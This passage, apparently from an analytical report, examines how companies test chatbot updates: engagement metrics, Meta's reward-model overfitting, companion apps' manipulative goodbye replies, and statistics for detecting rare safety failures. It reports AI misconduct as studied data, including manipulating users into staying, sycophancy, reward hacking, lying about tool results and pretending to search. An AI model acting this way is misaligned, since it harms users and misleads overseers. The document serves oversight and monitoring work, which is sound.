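The tests measured engagement breadth and depth over a week. For breadth, Meta takes the share of periods (presumably days) in which each user was active, then averages this over everyone in the arm. Someone who chats on two days out of seven contributes 2/7. For depth, it takes each user's total engagement, which could be messages or minutes, and averages it only over users who were active that week. The reported lift is the percentage difference between the test and control averages.

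Seven of the eight versions had a positive lift on both measures. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

Depth can rise because light users leave. Suppose 50 users send 40 messages a week and another 50 send four, for a depth of 22 messages. An update then drives away 25 of the light users and doesn't affect anyone else. Depth rises 27%, to 28, although nobody is writing more. Breadth would fall here, so a company should look at both. It can also average total use over everyone in the arm, counting those who left as zero. That average falls from 22 to 21.

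Neither measure shows whether users are better off. Nie and colleagues describe the product as centred on "entertainment, social connections and well-being", but they call breadth and depth the primary indicators of success. Meta also screened replies for safety and tracked features such as false refusals, formatting, positive sentiment and preachiness. These checks describe the replies, so they can't show whether someone became lonelier or regretted taking the model's advice. Over the 15 versions, the share of replies with positive sentiment rose from about 45% to 60%, and the share with a preachy tone fell from about 25% to under 18%. Both changes may well have been improvements, but a model that stopped challenging its users would probably score better on these measures too.

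Some of the engagement gains have innocent explanations. Letting characters draw pictures on request raised breadth by 1.7% in one test. Between versions 2 and 8, the share of replies that broke a character's instructions also fell from 26.6% to 5.8%, which should make the characters more enjoyable to talk to. But an engagement gain looks the same whether it comes from a useful feature or from flattery.

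Meta also trained partly for engagement. One of its smaller models predicted whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes of a reply, and Meta used those predictions to help select replies for training. A later rise in engagement is therefore weaker evidence that the model has improved, for the same reason that good ratings were weak evidence for HH.

### Why version 12 failed

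The exception was version 12, which raised breadth by only 0.05% and lowered depth by 2.9%. Before launch, Meta used reward models to compare the old and new versions' replies to the same prompts. The win rate is how often the new version's reply scores higher, and for successful versions it was usually 50 to 65%. Version 12 exceeded that range on prompts from user traffic, with a win rate of 70.7%, but its win rate on internal traffic was only 43.7%.

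Nie and colleagues conclude that the model had overfitted to the reward model. The chat model had learned to produce replies that the reward model scored too highly, so its high win rate did not carry over to real users. It had also started using many more emojis.

Meta now treats a very high win rate, or a wide gap between the two win rates, as a warning. It aims for a win rate of about 60% and stays below 65%. Versions 13 to 15 kept to this limit, and the engagement gains returned. The limit rests on one clear failure in eight launches, which is too little evidence for other companies to adopt the same number. The more useful lesson is that when a company trains a model to raise a score, an exceptionally high score may mean that training has exploited a weakness in the scoring.

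Meta applied this reasoning to its reward model but not to engagement, the standard it used to judge version 12 a failure. If another version had kept people talking with a habit that was bad for them, Meta would have counted its A/B test as a success.

### Holding people back at goodbye

Companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend or romantic partner, provide an example of such a habit. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) opens with an audit of six apps in which GPT-4o played the user. In each of 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o exchanged four messages with a companion and then said goodbye. On five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of the replies to the goodbye were emotionally manipulative, ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. None were manipulative on the sixth, Flourish, a wellness app owned by a public benefit corporation.

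The researchers then tested whether the tactics work. They had 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion built for the study and then send a goodbye. One group got an ordinary farewell, and five groups got manipulative replies taken from the audit. Everyone could then leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a single exchange from a fictional app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it. The app's ordinary farewell was slightly less warm than the one in the chat experiment.

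| Companion's reply to the goodbye | Further messages sent | Further seconds spent | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary farewell | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm, in role-play | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Demands an answer before the user leaves | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving so soon | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
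| Says that it exists only for the user | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

Every manipulative reply kept people longer, and De Freitas and colleagues found no sign that users stayed out of enjoyment. The hint kept people by making them curious. With the other replies, people who wrote more were often angry, and their answers tended to be short. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued, and in about three-quarters the user repeated that they wanted to leave. A depth metric that counts messages would register each of these protests as a gain, and so would a signal like Meta's, which records whether the user writes again within ten minutes.

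Retention would reveal some of this, but probably too late for a seven-day test. The clingiest and most coercive replies greatly increased people's intention to quit, so a company might see more engagement in the first week and lose users later. The hint kept people in the chat longest but did not significantly change their intention to quit, so a company that used it would have little reason to expect retention to fall. People might tire of the hint after seeing it repeatedly, but an experiment with one imagined exchange can't show that.

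The effect could be large enough to make a release look successful. On Flourish, 11.5% of real conversations contained a goodbye. If a hint added 3.4 messages to each of these, and the average conversation had ten messages, total messages would rise by 3.9%.

A company can also detect the problem by counting the messages that users send after saying goodbye. If users with the update send more of these than users in the control arm, the most likely explanations are bad. This check covers only people who say goodbye, and most conversations on the three services that De Freitas and colleagues examined ended without a goodbye.

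### Heavy use and loneliness

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week trial that OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran with 981 people. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use ChatGPT by text, in a neutral voice or in a more engaging voice, and to have personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. In every group, people who used ChatGPT more each day tended to be lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, and to socialise less.

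The extra use may not have caused the loneliness. The researchers randomised the type of voice and conversation, but participants chose how long to talk, and lonely people may talk to a chatbot more. A company therefore can't conclude that an update which increases use by 5% will make its users lonelier, but it also can't treat use as a sign of well-being when the heaviest users are, on average, doing worse.

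An A/B test of a model update can answer part of the causal question. The test assigns models to users at random, so if loneliness rises in only one arm, the update is the likely cause. To detect that rise, the company has to ask users about loneliness as well as count their messages.

### Harm that disappears in the average

Suppose 0.15% of a chatbot's users, which would be about 1.2 million people on ChatGPT, double the time they spend with it after an update, while everyone else's use stays the same. If those users started at average use, mean use rises by 0.15%, which looks like a small success. If they had started at ten times the average, mean use would rise by 1.5%, and the update would look even more successful.

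A concentrated effect like this is plausible. In the simulations by Williams, Carroll and colleagues, the models learned to manipulate only the susceptible 2% of users.

The company might not notice the rise. If each arm had a million users, and the standard deviation of use between people were 2.5 times the mean, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 0.35% between the arms, more than twice the effect of the update.

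Instead of using the mean, the company can count how many people have at least doubled their use since the month before the test. Suppose 5% of the control arm, or 50,000 people, do so without the update. The update adds about 1,400 more, while chance would typically produce a difference of about 300. The effect is much easier to see in the count than in the mean because a few people with very high totals can't obscure it.

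Many people who double their use are fine. They may have started a new job or be studying for exams. The company can use the count to detect that something has changed for a small group, and reviewers can then compare samples of heavy users' conversations from the two arms.

### When falling engagement is a real warning

People leave products that get worse. Version 12 scored well with the reward model, but Meta's users didn't like it, and the fall in depth helped to expose the problem. Kireyev's work on refusals suggests that people also tend to give up when a model declines their request. Retention is especially useful because it reflects people who leave without complaining. A clear fall in retention deserves an urgent review even if ratings are steady.

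Flattery can also drive people away. In the Reddit discussions that Noshin and colleagues studied, some users switched to another chatbot because of ChatGPT's flattery. One praised Grok for calling an offensive joke rude. Others stopped discussing personal matters with AI and used it only for practical tasks, or learned to skip the compliments. One person had felt confident about a project because of ChatGPT's praise, then lost all motivation when they realised how little the praise meant.

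But flattery attracts other people. A rough keyword count found negative feelings about sycophancy and related behaviour in about 9.5% of the discussion and positive ones in about 10%. Retention could therefore stay level even if an update drives away people who dislike flattery, because others come back more often. The company would then run its next A/B test on users who mind flattery less, and a still more flattering model would pass more easily. Retention also wouldn't show that some users no longer trust the chatbot with personal questions if they still use it for spreadsheets.

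Engagement can fall because a model serves its users better. A model that gets the answer right first time will receive fewer follow-up questions, and one that persuades a user to go to sleep at 3 a.m. will receive fewer messages that night. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *Position* that retention targets reward continued use even when less use would be better for the person.

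### Testing the remedies

Since both rises and falls can be bad, a company can set alarms in both directions. Before the test, the team writes down the range of change it expects in engagement and why, and a result well outside that range starts a review. This extends Meta's rule about win rates to engagement. Version 14's 8.8% rise in breadth would deserve a review unless Meta had expected it. Many of these results will have a harmless cause, so a surprising rise should not start a rollback automatically. An upper alarm could catch a habit that affects many conversations, such as trying to keep people talking after they say goodbye, but not the 0.15% in the earlier example.

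The reviewers can check whether the model has become more sycophantic. Bhattacharjee and colleagues built a grader that checks whether a user's claim needs correction and, if so, whether the reply corrected it. It matched the majority human label on 275 of 299 replies, and experts' judgements on about 93% of another 99. A company could use such a grader on both models' replies to the same prompts, with realistic user profiles included. If engagement and inappropriate agreement have both risen, the company has a good reason to stop widening the release. The grader makes too many mistakes to count very rare failures, but it should be adequate for detecting a broad change in the model's behaviour, provided it makes similar mistakes on both models.

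A company can look for slower changes by keeping a control group, perhaps 1% of users, on the old model for three or six months while everyone else gets the update, so there is time for novelty to wear off and for unhappy users to leave. Because the control group still has the original model, this can also reveal gradual drift that comparisons with the previous version miss.

To keep a long-term control group, the company has to pay to run an old model, and the people in the group go without improvements, possibly including safety improvements. If several updates have gone out in the meantime, the comparison can't show which of them caused the harm. By the time the harm shows up, 99% of users will have had the new model for months. A long-term control group is therefore a poor trigger for an early rollback, but it is useful for checking the fast metrics. If first-week gains often disappear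 by the third month, the company should give them less weight when it decides on the next release.

Breaking engagement down by heavy use and sensitive topic can uncover concentrated harm sooner, but the company has to define the groups carefully. It should identify heavy users from their behaviour before the test. If it uses behaviour during the test, an update that turns ordinary users into heavy ones will change who is in the group and make the comparison unfair. Topic is most safely identified from the first message someone writes after being assigned to a model, because the new model can't yet have influenced it.

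Checking more groups also produces more false alarms. If a company checks 20 independent groups, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, a harmless update has a 64% chance of setting off at least one. It is better to check a few groups chosen in advance, such as the 1% of users who use the model most and people whose first message is about a relationship or their mental health.

None of these breakdowns shows whether users' lives are getting better or worse, so the company also has to ask users directly. Anderson and colleagues recommend measuring outcomes such as regret and progress towards goals over days, weeks or longer, because single-session tests miss harms that build up slowly. They propose this for an optional mode that a developer would train for long-term well-being, but a company could also ask the same questions of random samples of users from both arms of an A/B test.

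Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments trusted the sycophantic model more and often called it "objective" or "fair", so a survey question about whether the chatbot gave good advice will probably favour the flattering model, just as ratings do. Questions about the person's life are safer, such as how much time they spent with friends, how they slept, or whether they regret something they did on the chatbot's advice. The company should also survey people who have stopped using the product, since they may be the ones it served worst.

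A survey of all users could easily miss the effect. In the live-chat experiment, the agreeable model lowered willingness to repair a conflict by about half a point on a seven-point scale, and 800 participants were enough to detect this because all of them had discussed a conflict. If only one in 50 people surveyed had done so, the average effect would be about 0.01 points, and the company would need two million people, 2,500 times as many, to detect it equally well. It would be better to survey consenting users in both arms whose first message was about a conflict.

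Some people will object that a company should not decide what is good for its users. Anderson and colleagues share part of this concern, and would let people choose whether they want an assistant that challenges them and override the assistant when they disagree. If people who value affirmation, such as some people coping with trauma or isolation, report in surveys that they are doing better weeks later with the more affirming model, the company should count this in the update's favour, even if its designers find the tone excessive.

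The last remedy is a rule that a gain in engagement can never override a safety alarm. Without this rule, a company might combine all its metrics into one score, for example by adding one point for each 1% rise in engagement and subtracting one point for each 10% rise in dangerous replies. An update that increased engagement by 8.8% and dangerous replies by 50% would then score 3.8 and pass. Under the rule, the rise in dangerous replies would stop the rollout regardless of engagement, and the company would use engagement only to choose between updates that had passed the safety checks.

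The rule should apply to reviews as well as automatic alarms, since the only warning about HH before its launch came from people. If testers or users have raised a serious concern, people's eagerness to return is no reason to close the review.

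## How many conversations does it take to see a rare failure?

A safety metric can stop a rollout only if the company has graded enough replies to detect a rise in failures. A few thousand may be enough for a common failure. But some of the most serious failures happen only a few times in every 100,000 replies, and a company may need to grade hundreds of thousands of replies from each model to tell a real increase from chance.

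### Forecasting failure rates

The most detailed public figures on how often chat models fail come from Williams and colleagues, who mainly wanted to test whether OpenAI could forecast these rates before a release. They took a random sample of conversations with the previous model, had the new model rewrite the last reply, and used graders to check the new replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The resulting rates were their forecast. After the release, they ran the same graders on the new model's real conversations to check how accurate the forecast was.

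The table covers nine of the 20 categories, all of them content that OpenAI does not allow. The figures are flagged replies per 100,000 in live ChatGPT traffic. They exclude business customers, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who had not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models.

| Failure | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
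| Extremism | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 4.6 | 1.3 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 2.4 | 9.4 | 7.2 | 12.3 | 7.9 |
| Self-harm | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 3.7 | 5.5 |
| Graphic violence | 7.7 | 11.3 | 11.4 | 13.7 | 11.5 |
| Hate | 11.4 | 38.0 | 17.8 | 39.0 | 25.1 |
| Help with non-violent crime | 31.0 | 23.6 | 13.2 | 11.4 | 12.0 |
| Harassment | 32.0 | 70.4 | 56.0 | 63.4 | 36.5 |
| Help with violent crime | 35.2 | 19.7 | 24.9 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
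| Other sexual content | 69.4 | 53.0 | 88.7 | 110.2 | 92.1 |

The forecasts usually predicted the direction of large changes correctly. Across the three model changes in the table, 13 rates rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, and the replayed conversations gave the right direction for 12 of them (92%). OpenAI's usual set of hard test prompts, which had made earlier models misbehave, gave the right direction for only seven (54%). Three of its six misses were on extremism, where the hard prompts had drawn no extremist replies from any of the models, so their results didn't indicate that the rate would change. Thirteen cases are too few to put much weight on the exact percentages.

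Predicting the size of a rate was harder. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 might be predicted as 15 or 6.7. For GPT-5.4, assuming that every rate would stay the same as under GPT-5.2 worked about as well overall. Replaying conversations did better mainly where rates changed a lot, which are the cases a company most wants to know about.

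The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which the model pretends to search the web. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies, but the live rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. GPT-5.2's rate had been 11.0, so they had forecast a drop, but the rate roughly tripled. The researchers attribute most of this error to differences between their replay set-up and the live product.

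Replaying conversations is still useful because a company can grade half a million replies from a new model before any user sees one, and learn which failures to watch most closely after launch. But the resulting forecast can be wrong by a factor of 21, so the company still needs to count failures in live traffic.

### How many replies each arm needs

Suppose a company compares a new model with a control arm of the same size, and grades n replies from each. Let p₀ be the old model's failure rate and p₁ the new one's. The number of replies it needs is approximately

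n = (z₁ + z₂)² / [2(√p₁ − √p₀)²]

For a one-sided test with a 1% false-alarm rate, z₁ is 2.33, and for 90% power (a 90% chance of detecting a real rise), z₂ is 1.28. The square of their sum is about 13. The formula uses square roots because large counts fluctuate more than small ones, and taking the square root makes the fluctuations about equal.

Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the rate of sexual content involving minors rose from 2.4 to 9.4 per 100,000. The square roots of these rates are 0.0049 and 0.0097, and the formula gives about 283,000 graded replies per arm. The next table shows the same calculation for other changes that Williams and colleagues measured, all between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

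| Failure | Old rate per 100,000 | New rate per 100,000 | Graded replies needed per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tool results | 65.0 | 206.8 | 16,000 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 322.3 | 257,000 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 2.4 | 9.4 | 283,000 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 63.4 | 2.8 million |
| Reinforcing delusional or manic beliefs | 3.5 | 5.2 | 3.9 million |

A 20% rise in fabricated facts takes about as many replies to detect as a fourfold rise in sexual content involving minors, because fabricated facts are much more common. The last row is the most worrying because a single bad reply in that category can do great damage, yet a company would need nearly four million graded replies from each model to be reasonably sure of noticing a 50% rise in the rate.

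A team can roughly estimate how many replies it needs to sample from the number of failures it expects in the control arm. To detect a fourfold rise, the control arm needs enough replies to produce about 6.5 expected failures. Detecting a doubling requires 38, and detecting a 10% rise requires about 2,700. If a failure happens once in a million replies, detecting a doubling requires 38 million replies per arm.

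ChatGPT's traffic is large enough for most of this, and OpenAI's main constraint is presumably the cost of grading. A smaller company may not have enough replies. If its product writes 50,000 replies a day and 5% of users have the update, the new model writes 2,500 replies a day and needs nearly four months to reach 283,000. Staying at 5% for that long may be impractical, in which case the company has to rely more on replayed conversations and hard test prompts.

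The share of replies that a company grades also affects how many users are harmed during the test. Among 283,000 replies at the higher failure rate, about 27 are failures, some 20 more than the old model would have produced. A company that grades every reply from the new model can end the test at that point. If it grades only one in 100, the new model has to write 28 million replies to provide the same number of graded ones, and about 2,700 of them will be failures. It is usually better to grade every reply in a small test arm than a small fraction of the replies in a large one.

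### When the count is zero

The first days of a rollout often bring no failures in the most serious categories, but this may be only weak evidence that such failures are rare. If a model fails at rate p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent replies is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After n replies without a failure, a company can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/n.

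Drug safety specialists use the same rule. When a side effect never appears in a trial, they take 3 divided by the number of patients as the upper limit on its risk, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the rule to tests of AI models. The largest test set it reviews has 2,100 prompts, and even a perfect result is consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.14%, or about 140 per 100,000. Every live rate in the first table is lower than that. Test prompts are much harder than ordinary messages, so the rates are not directly comparable, but a perfect result on a few thousand prompts is still weak evidence about rare failures.

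With 100,000 clean replies, the limit falls to 3 per 100,000. This rules out a rate as high as GPT-5.1's 9.4 for sexual content involving minors, but it does not show that the new model is better than GPT-5, whose rate was 2.4. A model with GPT-5's rate would produce 100,000 clean replies about 9% of the time.

The limit applies separately to each group of users. If only 2,000 of the 100,000 clean replies were in Swahili, the failure rate in Swahili could still be as high as 150 per 100,000. The rule also assumes that the grader catches every failure. If it catches only half of them, the limit doubles to 6/n.

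Williams and colleagues calculated a similar limit for failures that nobody had thought to look for. They assumed that their audit would detect any new kind of misbehaviour that appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations, and that there were at most ten new kinds to find. On those assumptions, they could be 95% confident of catching anything more common than about 2.9 per 100,000. The audit found nothing new. This is reassuring only to the extent that the first assumption holds, and the main evidence for that assumption is the retrospective test on calculator hacking.

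To show that a failure occurs less than once in ten million replies, a company would have to grade 30 million replies without finding one. OpenAI does not expect its replay method to measure anything rarer than about one message in 200,000. For rarer failures, a company learns more by trying hard to provoke them than by waiting for them to occur.

### Why repeated checking causes false alarms

The formula for n assumes that the company checks the results once, after all the replies are in. During a rollout, the team instead checks a dashboard every morning, and the alarm goes off if the difference passes the 1% threshold on any of those mornings. The counts vary randomly from day to day, so each extra check makes it more likely that a harmless update sets off the alarm.

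In *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments*, Molitor, Gosciak and Lindon (2026) simulated 1,000 survey experiments in which people choose between invented profiles and the tested feature has no effect. They applied an ordinary test with a 5% false-alarm rate after every ten participants, from the 100th to the 2,500th. About 35% of the experiments produced at least one false alarm. *Continuous Monitoring of A/B Tests without Pain* (2016) points out that this figure goes to 100% if the checking never stops. A team that keeps checking an ordinary test will therefore eventually roll back every update, even the harmless ones.

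A sequential test solves the problem by requiring more evidence at each look. *Always Valid Inference* (Johari and Pekelis, 2015) presents such tests for A/B dashboards, designed so that people can watch the results continuously and stop whenever they like. Netflix uses sequential tests for new versions of its software. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (2022) reports that the tests have caught bugs and slowdowns there, and that they let software stop a bad release without a developer watching.

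Confidence intervals that allow continuous checking are somewhat less sensitive than ordinary ones. When Molitor and colleagues reanalysed a survey of 18,021 people in 15 European countries, ordinary intervals detected 24 of 27 effects and the continuous versions detected 20. Both methods found the strongest effects. The lost sensitivity seems worth accepting in a rollout, because a company that can stop early will usually need fewer replies to catch a large rise in failures.

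### A sequential test for a rare failure

A simple version of such a test needs only a running total. Suppose the company knows the old model's rate is 2.4 per 100,000 and wants to catch a fourfold rise, to 9.6. The evidence for a rise starts at 1. A failure is four times as likely at the higher rate, so each failure multiplies the evidence by 4. A clean reply is slightly less likely at the higher rate, so each one multiplies the evidence by about 0.999928. About 9,600 clean replies halve the evidence, and about 19,000 cancel out one failure. The alarm goes off when the evidence reaches 100.

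An alarm level of 100 keeps the false-alarm rate to at most 1%, however often the company checks. If the failure rate has not changed, the multipliers average exactly 1, so the evidence behaves like the money of a gambler who brings one dollar to a fair game. The gambler's chance of ever reaching 100 dollars can't exceed 1%, because otherwise the gambler could stop there and come out ahead on average, which a fair game doesn't allow. Ville's inequality gives the general result that an alarm level of 1/α keeps the false-alarm rate to at most α. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) uses the same theory to spot AI agents that are heading for failure partway through a task. It also shows that evidence built from the ratio of the two probabilities grows faster on average than any other kind with the same guarantee.

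The next table shows how many failures it takes to set off the alarm, depending on how many replies the company has graded.

| Replies graded | Failures expected at 2.4 per 100,000 | Failures expected at 9.4 per 100,000 | Failures that set off the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 4 |
| 50,000 | 1.2 | 4.7 | 6 |
| 100,000 | 2.4 | 9.4 | 9 |
| 200,000 | 4.8 | 18.8 | 14 |

The average wait is easiest to calculate with logarithms. If the true rate is 9.4 per 100,000, the logarithm of the evidence grows on average by 0.000094 × ln 4 − 0.000072, or about 0.000058, with each reply. Reaching ln 100, or 4.6, therefore takes about 79,000 graded replies. The real average is about 9,000 higher because the last failure usually pushes the evidence past 100.

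This is fewer than the 283,000 replies that the ordinary test needs in each of two arms, but partly because the sequential test here has no control arm and takes the base rate as known. With a known base rate, the ordinary test would need only about 141,000 replies. So the saving from stopping early is a little under half, and the rest comes from assuming the base rate is known.

The test would also usually miss a doubling of the rate, from 2.4 to 4.8 per 100,000, because its multipliers suit a fourfold rise and the evidence tends to shrink when the true rate is below about 5.2. Lindon and Malek (2020), in *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data*, deal with this by averaging the evidence over many possible sizes of change, so nobody has to guess the size in advance.

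Faults that begin late take longer to detect. After 200,000 replies at the old rate, the evidence will typically have fallen to about 0.0004. If an edit to the system prompt then quadruples the failure rate, the evidence has to recover from that low value, and the alarm takes about 212,000 further replies instead of 79,000. This delay matters because many of the documented faults came from changes around the model, some of them long after its release. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, recommends methods designed to detect a change at an unknown time. One classic method resets the evidence to 1 whenever it falls below 1, so it never has to recover from a very low value. However, the company loses the 1% guarantee over the model's whole life, because a test that keeps resetting will eventually raise a false alarm. The company has to choose the alarm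 level according to how often it can tolerate one.

### Watching twenty categories

A company that runs this test on each of 20 categories, with every alarm level at 100, could get false alarms on up to 20% of harmless updates. To bring the total back to 1%, it can raise each alarm level to 2,000, which limits the false-alarm rate in each category to 0.05%. This works whether or not the categories are related to each other.

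The evidence takes only about 65% longer to reach a level 20 times as high, because each failure multiplies it. The average wait for the fourfold rise goes from 79,000 graded replies to about 130,000. Still, every unnecessary category delays the alarm for the ones that matter. The company can also divide the 1% unevenly, giving a larger share to the most serious failures.

A false-alarm rate of 1% per release is fairly strict. At ten releases a year, it means about one false alarm in a decade. A company that can easily review an alarm before rolling anything back may well prefer a rate of 5% or 10% in exchange for a shorter wait.

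### When a few users account for most failures

All these calculations treat graded replies as independent. Xie argues that replies from a deployed chat model are not independent, because users adapt to what the model has told them and each reply becomes part of the context for the next. Someone who gets one reply that feeds a delusion may continue the conversation for hours and get 30 more like it.

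The sequential test sets off the alarm if four failures occur within the first 13,000 replies, and all four could come from one person's conversation. That person may need urgent help, but one conversation is poor evidence that the update has made the model worse for everyone else. When failures can cluster like this, the 1% false-alarm rate no longer holds.

Ordinary tests also need more replies when failures cluster within users. If every affected user produces five failures, 25 failures represent only five separate events, so the company needs about five times as many replies, or 1.4 million per arm instead of 283,000.

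The simplest remedy is to count affected users. Molitor and colleagues treat each survey participant as one unit, however many questions that person answers, and a company can likewise count only each user's first failure in both arms. The base rate must then also be per user. The company should also keep the count of failing replies, since an update could leave the number of affected users unchanged but make each of them suffer for longer.

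Grading a small random sample of replies also reduces the effect of clustering. If the company grades only 1% of replies, it will rarely pick two failures from the same user, so failures that come in clusters of five per user add only about 4% to the number of replies it needs to grade. But many more failures reach users while the company collects that sample. It can avoid both problems by giving the update to a small group of users, grading every reply they receive, and counting affected users instead of failures.

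### When the base rate moves

The wait of 79,000 replies depended on knowing that the old model's failure rate was 2.4 per 100,000. Estimating that rate to within about 10% takes roughly 100 failures, which means grading more than four million replies.

The bigger difficulty is that the rate changes over time. In the GPT-5 series, the median category's rate varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models.

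Suppose a news story changes what people ask about, and the failure rate doubles to 4.8 per 100,000 under both the old and new models. A test that still assumes 2.4 will count the extra failures as evidence against the update. If the higher rate lasts and the test keeps running, the chance of a false alarm rises from 1% to about 56%. If the rate triples, a false alarm is practically certain. A historical comparison can just as easily pass a worse model, because in a quiet month that model could produce no more failures than the old one did in a busy month.

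Running a control arm at the same time removes most of this problem. Lindon and Malek borrow an example from the statistician Abraham Wald, in which a tester wants to know whether a modified gun is more accurate than the original on a windy day. If both guns fire at the same moment, every gust affects them equally, and the tester can compare their hits. Likewise, if two arms are the same size and the models are equally good, the next failure is equally likely to come from either arm, whatever the failure rate is that week.

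The company can build a sequential test from this that ignores clean replies. To look for a fourfold rise, the test multiplies the evidence by 1.6 for each failure in the new arm and by 0.4 for each failure in the control arm. As before, it raises the alarm when the evidence reaches 100. If the rate doubles in both arms, failures arrive faster, but the false-alarm rate stays at or below 1%.

Lindon and Malek describe a streaming company that was comparing two versions of its sign-up pages. The sign-up rates changed over time, contrary to a common assumption in such experiments, but the ratio between the two versions' rates held steady. By testing the ratio, the company could have picked the better version after about one week instead of nine. In another case, a similar test detected a bug that affected about 60% of devices in less than a second, because the company was counting successful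 video starts, which happen constantly. Chat companies can't detect rare failures this quickly, because any test has to wait for the failures to occur.

Not knowing the base rate makes the wait longer. To detect the rise from 2.4 to 9.4, the two-arm test needs about 24 failures on average, or about 208,000 graded replies in each arm. The historical comparison needs 79,000, less than two-fifths as many, and doesn't require the company to grade a control arm. This is presumably why people are tempted to use historical baselines.

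The company can avoid much of this increase in replies from the new model early in a rollout, when most users still have the old model and control replies are plentiful. If it grades nine control replies for every reply from the new model, the alarm takes about 94,000 replies from the new model, close to the figure for a known base rate. The company must also grade 850,000 control replies, which adds computing costs but exposes nobody to the update. A company that cares more about limiting users' exposure than about grading costs should prefer this arrangement to two equal arms.

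A historical baseline can still catch a rise so far beyond any recorded weekly swing that no careful comparison is needed. It can also catch a fault that affects both arms at once. Google warns that a test version and its control often share parts of the same system, so both can get worse together, and advises operators to keep some absolute limits as well.

Detecting smaller rises in rare failures may require keeping the control arm for longer than the rollout schedule allows. Uber's example schedule reaches everyone on the fifth day. A chat company on the same schedule could keep 5% of users on the old model for a few more weeks to continue testing for failures too rare to show up in the first four days.

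## How should thresholds reflect severity?

An alarm level of 100 treats every kind of failure alike. A chat model's failures range from inventing a quotation to encouraging someone to kill themselves, and a company should act on much weaker evidence of the second. How much weaker depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

### When a 2% chance is enough

Let p be the probability, on the evidence so far, that an update has made a particular failure more common. Let C be the cost of a needless rollback, and H the harm that a rollback would prevent if the update really is worse. A company that rolls back has a 1 − p chance of wasting C. A company that leaves the update in place has a p chance of allowing H. Rolling back is the better choice when

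p × H > (1 − p) × C

or, rearranged,

p > C / (C + H)

If a missed regression and a needless rollback are equally harmful, the company should roll back once a regression is more likely than not. If a missed regression is 50 times as harmful (H = 50C), the threshold is a 1/51 probability of regression, or about 2%. Of every 51 rollbacks at exactly that threshold, 50 would be needless, and their combined harm would equal the harm prevented by the other one.

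Doctors face the same choice when they don't know whether a patient is ill. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* traces their version of the rule to a 1975 paper by Pauker and Kassirer. If a treatment's benefit is nine times its harm, for example, it is worth giving when the probability of disease is above 10% (Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues, 2014, *How do physicians decide to treat*). *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* points out that clinicians may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, but want near certainty before starting chemotherapy.

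A company can estimate p from its own history and the sequential test. Suppose one update in 100 makes a certain grave failure four times as common. Before launch, the odds that a new update does this are 1 to 99, and multiplying them by the test's evidence gives the current odds. When the evidence reaches 100, the odds are about even, so an alarm level of 100 suits a failure for which H equals C. If H is 50 times C, the company should roll back at odds of 1 to 50, which takes evidence of only about 2. If the failure normally occurs 2.4 times per 100,000 replies, a single failure among the first 9,600 graded replies is enough, but about one harmless update in five would also produce one by then.

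Few companies would roll back a fifth of their sound updates. But the same rule applies to less burdensome responses. If an urgent review is a hundredth of the burden of a rollback and would expose a real regression in time, it is worthwhile when the chance of a regression is above about 1 in 5,000. The company can therefore start a review on very weak evidence. During the review, the H in the rollback decision is only the harm the update could do before the review ends, so the threshold for an immediate rollback is higher than 2%.

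The threshold also depends on how many users have the update. Suppose a bad update would do 50C of harm a day at full release, and the company will know much more tomorrow. At 5% of users, waiting a day risks 2.5C of harm, and the threshold for rolling back today is 29%. At full release, the threshold is 2%. This assumes that C stays the same, although a rollback that disrupts fewer people probably does less harm. A team usually becomes more confident in an update as the rollout widens, with some reason if nothing has gone wrong. But it still needs to be quicker to roll back at full release, because each day of a real fault does 20 times as much harm as it did at 5%.

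### Why a weighted sum fails

A company could combine all failures into a single score. It would give each kind of failure a weight, multiply that weight by the failure's rate, add up the results and roll back if the total rose too far.

The next table applies this to the rates that Williams and colleagues measured for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 in a filtered part of ChatGPT's traffic. The weights are invented for illustration. Rates are per 100,000 replies, and a few of the GPT-5.2 figures are 0.1 higher than in the previous section because they include a statistical adjustment.

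| Failure | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | Change | Weight | Effect on score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 322.3 | +54.6 | 1 | +55 |
| Lying about tool results | 65.0 | 206.8 | +141.8 | 1 | +142 |
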